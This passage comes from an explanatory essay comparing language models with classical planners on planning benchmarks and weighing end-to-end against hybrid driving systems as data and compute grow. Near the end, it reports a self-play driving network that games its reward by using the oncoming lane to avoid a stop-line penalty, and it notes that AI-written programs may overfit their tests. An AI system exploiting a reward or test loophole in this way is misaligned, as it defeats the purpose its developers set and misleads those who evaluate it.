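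Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, and the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as the widely used planner LAMA (204). GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name with a random string, to see how much the models rely on the meaning of words such as "truck" and "drive". The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner.

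| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern on a floor | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
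| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: coordinate planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| All | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks depends on the choice of domains. Without Spanner and Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would have led 181 tasks to 156. Language models did especially well in these two domains, where the same actions repeat many times. In Spanner, for example, the agent can pick up every spanner on the way to the gate and then tighten the nuts one by one. If a language model finds this routine, it can write out the plan without the search that a general planner needs.

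Rovers has no such shortcut, because up to 29 rovers must divide the samples, photographs and transmissions among themselves. The lift puzzle has a simple routine, but it involves up to 470 passengers, and some plans take more than 1,400 steps. A model that made one mistake per thousand steps would get most plans of that length wrong.

The three classical planners in the study also have different strengths. The best planner's results in each domain add up to 253 tasks, so running all three side by side would have beaten Gemini with only two extra processor cores. A hybrid that ran both Gemini and Scorpion Maidu, and kept any plan that passed validation, would have solved at least 279 tasks. That is at least 34 more than Gemini alone, a gain of at least 9.4 points from adding the planner.

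### Did Gemini recognise the puzzles?

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks, GPT-5 solved 53 fewer, and GPT-4.1 solved none, down from 20. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the domain anyway. For instance, it identified Sokoban from the grid and the rules for pushing. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains.

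Recognising a domain doesn't seem to have helped Gemini much. Its total fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others, a loss of seven tasks in each group. But all eight domains were public before the test, so the model may have learned useful strategies for them in training, even though the individual tasks were new. Newly invented domains would be a stricter test. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included two, about hospital beds and computer servers, and did not find them systematically harder than the classic ones. But they tested only older models such as GPT-4o, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the 360 tasks with models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

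### Computing time and shortest plans

Classical planners typically solve these tasks within seconds on one processor core. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and take much longer. It would therefore make sense to run the planner first and call the model only when the planner fails. On these 360 tasks, that would have meant calling Gemini 126 times.

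The comparison also counts any valid plan as a success, regardless of length. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt the towers from scratch, which wastes steps when some blocks are already in the right place. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task requires a shortest plan. Unlike a language model, some of these planners can guarantee that no shorter plan exists.

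Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, appear to contradict this. They gave Gemini 3 Pro block puzzles in which each goal block starts in a different tower and the goal is to stack these blocks into one tower. The bottom goal block already stands on the table. The length of the shortest plan is

2 · (number of blocks on top of the goal blocks) + 2 · (number of goal blocks − 1),

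because every block in the way takes two actions to remove, and every goal block except the bottom one takes two to stack. With three goal blocks and eleven blocks on top of them, that is 26 actions. Gemini found shortest plans for some puzzles with more than 100 goal blocks. A classical planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the puzzles within its limit of 60 seconds.

Gemini's detailed results are weaker than the abstract's claim that it tracks the optimum with "near-perfect precision". In the main test with many goal blocks, about 58% of its plans were valid and 21% were optimal, so only about a third of the valid plans were as short as possible. With two goal blocks per tower, the share of optimal plans fell to 10%. The puzzles can also be solved by clearing the goal blocks and then stacking them in order, which a few lines of code could do instantly. The test is therefore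 weak evidence about finding shortest plans in tasks without such a recipe.

### Why checking is easier than planning

A checker goes through a plan once, step by step. If ten actions are applicable in every state, checking a 20-step plan takes 20 tests, but there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of that length. A planner with good heuristics skips nearly all of these, although in the worst case the search still grows exponentially. Checking can also be slow if the plan is enormous, as with the Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a billion moves with 30 disks.

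This difference is the main argument for having a model propose plans and a symbolic checker accept or reject them. A bad plan then wastes only time. The checker VAL reports the first step that fails and the preconditions it violates, which the model can use in its next attempt. Gemini solved 68% of the tasks at the first attempt, so three independent attempts would solve 97%. The real gain would be smaller, because a task that is too large for the model at the first attempt will probably still be too large at the third.

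Having the same model review its own actions is a poor substitute for a symbolic check. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran agents that acted one step at a time, and a single inapplicable action ended the run. On solvable tasks, 67% of runs ended this way, and 66% still did when another call to the same model reviewed each action beforehand. A symbolic check would have stopped all of these actions, though the agents might not have found better ones. The agents could also ask for the current state at any time, but did so before only 7% of their actions.

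However, the checker needs a formal model of the task, and anyone who has that model can also run a classical planner with little extra effort. A language model is then most useful where the planner's search fails, as it often did in Childsnack.

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, suggest using a language model to write the planner. The model writes code for a family of tasks, engineers test the code, and the program then solves each new task without calling the model again. In *GenePlan* (2026), planners that GPT-4o wrote and improved over many rounds scored 0.91 for plan quality, where 1 means matching the best plan that any method found. The classical planner Fast Downward scored 0.93 with a 30-minute time limit.

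### Who writes the formal model?

Corrêa's language models received finished PDDL files, but most people would describe a task in words. A person or a program then has to translate that description into PDDL before a planner or a checker can use it.

Large language models work well when they translate only the goal into PDDL. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on informal goals from video game testers. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best reached 96%.

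The rules are harder to translate. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu had nine models from 2025 write the actions for about 100 domains. On average, 32% to 65% of the files had no formal errors at first, depending on the method, and 87% to 93% had none after up to three rounds of correction. The models were worst at preconditions, probably because people usually describe what an action does without saying what it requires.

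A missing precondition is dangerous because the checker can't detect it. Suppose the translated "unstack" action lacks the requirement that nothing is on top of the block. The planner may then pull a block out of the middle of a tower, and VAL will accept the plan because it checks it against the same faulty file. *SokoBench* (2026) reports errors of this kind in files written by GPT-5-mini, some of which were formally correct but described the wrong puzzle. These errors count toward M, the world-model loss in the earlier sum. *PDDLCoder* (2026) looks for them by running the finished plan in a separate simulation of the task, which works only if a simulation exists.

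Language models also have trouble with long translations. If each of 100 cities has a road to every other, one sentence can describe the network, but PDDL needs 9,900 separate facts, one for each direction of each road. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* shows that models often fail at such translations and do better when they write a short program that generates the PDDL.

Translating the problem in stages can also help. In *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026), the task was to find a series of chemical reactions that produces a given molecule. A planner solved every task when three of the models translated the problem in stages, but none when the same models wrote the PDDL directly from the chemical notation. A planner's score can therefore depend almost entirely on the translation.

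### When no plan exists

A checker can reject any number of bad plans without proving that no good one exists. A system that only proposes and checks plans will keep trying an impossible task until someone stops it, and its user can't tell whether the task is impossible or just hard.

A classical planner can prove that no plan exists by examining every reachable state, if it has enough time. Sometimes the proof is very short. In one of Miro-Lopez-Feliu's tasks, a robot has to carry balls to another room, but its two grippers are neither free nor holding anything. It cannot pick up or drop a ball, so it can only move. With two rooms, it can reach only two states, and neither satisfies the goal. In general, a proof can consist of any set of states that contains the initial state, contains no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. A separate program can check all three conditions.

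The four older language models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognized that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 runs. When the models did not act step by step, more than half of their successes came from one task, in which the grippers were useless. Newer models do much better when they reason before answering. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.4 claimed to see a route through 25 of 28 unsolvable mazes when it answered without reasoning, but through only six when it reasoned first.

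It is less clear how far this improvement extends. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models and longer reasoning improved judgements about single actions but hardly improved judgements about which states are reachable. The models tested had at most 27 billion parameters, so the best current models may not have this weakness.

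The most recent result is much better. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) introduces 1,000 everyday planning problems in Bangla, such as arranging appointments and sharing out relief supplies. GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 99.6% of the 256 impossible problems as impossible and solved 98.4% of the others. These problems are far smaller than the competition tasks, and each one includes all the relevant facts.

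Even this accuracy may not be enough to trust the model when it rejects a request as impossible. GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly rejected 0.8% of the possible requests. About a quarter of the benchmark's requests are impossible, so only 2% of the model's rejections were wrong. If only 1% of requests were impossible and the error rates stayed the same, about 44% of its rejections would be wrong. A checker that catches bad plans can't catch wrong rejections, because there is no plan to check. Passing the rejected requests to a classical planner would catch some of them, because any valid plan it finds proves that the request was possible.

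## Will more data and computing power close or reverse the gap?

GPT-3.5 solved none of the planning tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set, and a few generations later Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of them than any classical planner did. If learned control of cars and robots improves in the same way, end-to-end policies will overtake hybrid systems wherever they are still behind. But hybrids contain neural networks too, so they also benefit from more data and faster computers, and the outcome depends on which kind of system improves faster.

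### The Bitter Lesson and two replies

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and more general methods that make better use of growing computing power overtake these programs. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

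Sutton's general methods are learning and search, so he is arguing against hand-written knowledge, not against planning as such. A chess engine that searches deeper on each new computer is a good example of the methods he favors, while a list of rules for passing stopped vans is hand-written knowledge.

CaRL, the planner trained by reinforcement learning on nuPlan and CARLA, is a small example of the lesson. Jaeger and colleagues compared its simple reward with an older one based on a hand-written planner's choices. With 256 samples in each training update, the older reward led to a driving score of 34 in CARLA, and the simple reward led to 21. With 1,024 samples, the simple reward's score rose to 38 and the older one's fell to 2, because the network got stuck keeping the car still in the right position, which earned a decent reward.

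The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that engineers still build in knowledge, but now put it into the design of the network. Image networks, for example, look for the same pattern in every part of a picture because people designed them to.

A second reply is that hybrids also improve with more data and computing power. Better perception reduces the information lost in grounding (G), better learned forecasts reduce errors in the world model (M), and faster computers reduce the loss from cutting a search short (S). For example, when the chess program Leela got a stronger network, its play with search improved too. The hand-written parts change only when somebody rewrites them.

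### How driving improves with scale

Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, trained the camera-based network BevAD on five datasets, each about twice the size of the last. They measured closed-loop driving on 220 short routes in CARLA. One version outputs a single path, and its gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes. This kind of network tends to average the options in its data, such as overtaking and waiting, even when the average is a bad choice. The other version generates its path the way Diffusion Planner does, which lets it settle on one option. Its success rate kept rising by about the same amount with each doubling of the data. Adding 8,000 routes to a standard dataset raised its success rate from 55.3% to 72.7%.

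BevAD learned by copying PDM-Lite, the rule-based planner that gets the details of each staged emergency from the simulator. Its curve therefore shows how quickly a network with cameras approaches a planner with far better information, but is weak evidence about whether the network would ever overtake it.

One design choice also made as much difference as the extra data. BevAD first turns its images into an internal map of 100 × 100 cells. When Holtz and colleagues hid the outer edges of this map and merged the remaining cells into blocks of 4 × 4, an early version's success rate rose from 36.4% to 57.4% with the same data. They suspect that the full map had led the network to rely on irrelevant details far from the road. This supports Brooks's point, since people chose the restriction. The improvement would not have shown up in open-loop scoring, because the average path error only fell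 from 1.45 m to 1.43 m.

CaRL's results are also closed-loop, but with perfect perception. CaRL's score in CARLA rose from 31 to 64 when Jaeger and colleagues increased its training from 10 million samples to 300 million. At that rate, about 22 points for each tenfold increase, CaRL would match PDM-Lite's 73 with 2.5 times as many samples. But two measurements are far too few to establish a trend, and the longer training run also used larger updates.

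Waymo's study covers a wider range of model sizes but mostly measures prediction error. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 networks with up to 118 million parameters, using 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The networks receive object positions and a map, and predict how the road users in a scene will move. Their prediction error L fell with the amount of training computation C roughly as

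L = L∞ + a · C^(−b),

where L∞ is a part of the error that more computation does not remove.

Baniodeh and colleagues then trained the networks briefly to follow a route and tested them in 30-second closed-loop simulations. A simple formula chose among 128 paths that the network proposed, favouring typical paths and those that made more progress. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the score partly measures similarity to human driving. The number of failures fell along a similar curve, also with a constant term.

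This result is consistent with the earlier finding that open-loop scores predict driving poorly, because that finding came from comparing networks with different designs, while Waymo changed only the scale of one design. The meaning of the constant terms is also unclear. Part of L∞ must be real unpredictability, since nobody can know whether the car ahead will turn left or right, and this need not cause bad driving. Baniodeh and colleagues also mention the limited size of the dataset and details that the perception system leaves out, which a hybrid with the same perception would lose too.

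The largest experiment, reported by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used no recorded driving. It used GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple in which up to 150 simulated road users share one neural network and learn from each other's behaviour. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

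Apple's tests were closed-loop and used object positions instead of camera images. In nuPlan's reactive traffic, the network scored 93.8, compared with 92.1 for the version of PDM-Closed that drives identically. On a set of CARLA routes easier than CaRL's, it scored 92, compared with 83 for the best rule-based planner. The network learned some skills very late in training. In one test, an accident forces several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million training steps the cars crashed, after 10 billion they merged unreliably, and after 100 billion they all got through.

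Self-play can also help train a camera-based network. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, first trained a teacher that receives object positions. A second network then drove every car in a simple simulated world, using only rendered images, and learned what the teacher would have done in each situation it got into. In closed-loop tests, ordinary imitation stopped improving after about 100 million steps, but this method continued to improve. The best network, after being adapted to real images, scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, compared with 32.7 for UniAD. That is still below the 41.8 that Look's best textbook planner scored in a very similar test.

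These studies all show that learned driving improves with scale, but none tested a hybrid at each amount of data, so they cannot show how quickly the gap is changing.

### When would the two curves cross?

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Let N be the amount of training data, and let

hybrid error = 0.05 + 0.2 · N^(−0.5)

end-to-end error = N^(−0.3).

The hybrid's fixed term, 0.05, represents mistakes that more data cannot remove, such as those caused by a missing manoeuvre or a false assumption in the planner's world model. Its other term represents its learned perception, which improves quickly. The end-to-end policy has no fixed term, but it improves more slowly because it has to learn everything from data.

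| Amount of data N | End-to-end error | Hybrid error | Hybrid error with a better world model (fixed term 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.1% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 12.6% | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| 20,000 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 million | 1.6% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 4.5 million | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 million | 0.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

In this model, the curves cross near N = 20,000. If engineers reduce the planner's fixed error from 0.05 to 0.01, the crossing moves to about 4.5 million, which is 225 times as much data. If the amount of data doubled every year, that would delay the crossing by almost eight years.

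The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that the end-to-end policy has no fixed term. If the policy had one of 0.02, it would never catch up with the improved hybrid. Waymo's closed-loop curve does have a fixed term, but it may come from the data or the scoring rather than from learning. The hybrid's fixed term is equally uncertain, because more data can add manoeuvres that the planner lacked if a network proposes the paths and the planner only selects among them.

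### Replacing search with training

Extra training can also do some of the work of a search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On the largest board, a program with ten times as much training computation could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search computation. Therefore

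search computation needed ∝ (training computation)^(−1.18),

because 10^1.18 is about 15.

Suppose a program has to examine 225 positions before each move. If its network stays the same size, ten times as much training reduces this to 15 positions, and a hundred times as much reduces it to one, which means the program plays the network's choice without looking ahead. Training happens once but search happens at every move, so the extra training is worthwhile if the program plays enough games.

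Jones's networks still learned from a search of 64 positions per move, so more training removed the planner only from the finished program. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength also grows predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but this does not establish that training replaces search at the same rate in those games.

The amount of search that training can replace may be very different for robots. A Hex program has the exact rules, so more computing power gives it more practice at the real game. A robot's simulator may be wrong about how a shirt folds or how much grip a tyre has, and more practice in it can reinforce the error. More search can reinforce it too, as in the control tasks where looking further ahead made a planner worse. If extra search doesn't help a robot, extra training can't be equated with a fixed amount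 of search.

Robots also have to act within a time limit, and a larger network can take longer to choose each action, whereas a Hex program can take the extra time. Waymo's study found a similar trade-off, though only for prediction error. Drawing more sample paths from a small network made it competitive with a larger one up to a point, after which the larger network had lower error for the same computation. For the same amount of training computation, the best driving network was also about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so a car's computer may be less of a limit than the size of language models suggests.

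### Average scores and rare failures

A system's average score can improve while its most serious failures hardly change. Even a planner that passes all 1,118 tests in Val14 could fail as often as once in 373 tests, by the same 95% calculation as for deaths per mile. Each test lasts 15 seconds, so this would be about one failure every hour and a half of driving.

GIGAFLOW's results show that a failure rate can depend heavily on the test. In its own simulator, surrounded by copies of itself set to drive cautiously, the network averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents, or 17.5 years of non-stop driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested it on 44,097 eight-second scenes from Waymo's recordings, where it had 187 collisions. They judged that five of these were avoidable and the network's fault, which is about one for every 20 hours of driving. Sensor errors and erratic simulated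 cars contributed to these five, and the recorded scenes may be harder than ordinary driving. But the other cars also behaved differently from those the network had trained with. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this as a main challenge for self-play, because a network that maximises its reward among copies of itself may coordinate badly with people.

Recordings of human driving contain few serious accidents. At the human crash rate on Waymo's streets, the 5.6 million miles in Waymo's scaling study would include only about 21 injury crashes. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect large fleets to help, because a car can send back each moment when its driver had to correct it, and nobody has to label those examples by hand. A simulator can produce rare events more easily. The GIGAFLOW simulator also skips about 80% of its samples, mostly ordinary driving from which the network has little left to learn. Skipping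 them more than doubled the training speed and produced a more reliable driver.

More data does not fix a mistake in the reward. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach with networks a tenth of the size and a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. Their better network had collision rates with cars and pedestrians broadly similar to GIGAFLOW's, but it scored 29 on one set of CARLA routes, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93. Much of the difference came from red lights and stop signs. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 of their network's red-light violations. About 84% seemed to result from a difference between their definition of a violation and CARLA's. In the other 16%, the car used the oncoming lane to avoid the stop line, because the penalty covered only its own lane.

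Further training with the same reward could make the network better at this trick, whereas a hand-written rule could forbid it immediately if the rule's author had considered the oncoming lane. Adding a rule may therefore suddenly reduce a hybrid's rare failures while barely changing its average score. An end-to-end policy could lead on average performance for years while the hybrid remains better at avoiding particular kinds of accident.

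A single score can also hide how serious the failures are. In HUGSIM's extreme scenarios, a network trained on human driving scored 32.5 and Rowe and colleagues' best self-play network scored 21.6. The first network often escaped attacking cars by driving fast. But across all scenarios it collided at an average of 5.27 m/s, compared with 1.95 m/s for the self-play network, which corresponds to about seven times the energy.

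### Can AI make planners cheaper to build?

The fixed term in the hybrid's error falls only when the planner improves, which has usually required expensive engineering. AI can now do some of this work. In 2026, *GenePlan* and the StarCraft II experiments of Huang and Xiao showed that language models can write effective planners and game-playing programs. In the StarCraft experiments, the newer model did far better than the older one. A hybrid's planner may therefore also improve with each generation of AI models.

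Sutton's lesson is harder to apply when an AI produces a readable program by writing and testing many versions, because that program is also a product of learning and search. Its performance could improve with more computing power, and engineers could still inspect every rule.

An AI agent could write a manoeuvre that a driving planner lacks, test it in thousands of simulated scenes and keep it only if the score improves. A few such additions can matter a lot, as lane changes did for PDM-Closed. But the program may fit the test too closely, like the StarCraft programs that did badly at a harder setting.

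AI could also reduce the work of writing proofs. A proof checker applies the same test to proofs written by people and by machines, so a faulty attempt wastes time but does not create a false guarantee. Developers could then prove a safety property again after every software update. They would still have to state the right property under the right assumptions, or a machine-written proof could have the same kind of gap as the 2017 proof of the safe following distance.

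AI coding agents can help build end-to-end policies too, for example by writing simulators, rewards and training code. The agents give hybrids an advantage only if they reduce the cost of building rules and world models by more than the cost of training.

### Which results would favour each forecast?

| Measurement | Would favour end-to-end policies | Would favour hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| The same network with and without a rule-based check, at several amounts of data | The check's benefit shrinks to zero, including for serious crashes | The check still prevents serious crashes at every scale |
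| Closed-loop failures with much more data | They keep falling | They level off above the hybrid's failure rate |
| Self-play networks in real cars | They fail about as rarely as in varied simulations | They fail in new ways around human drivers |
| Rules written by AI | Each fix causes new failures or makes the car too cautious | They remove failures faster than retraining does, with little loss of progress |

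The first measurement is the easiest to make, and there is already a hint from nuPlan, where rules added less to *PlanScope*'s improved version of PLUTO than to the original. If this pattern continues, a selection step will eventually add nothing to the average score in simulation. But the two systems may take much longer to converge when the measure is serious crashes, which a company with a large fleet could test by running the same comparison on its logs.
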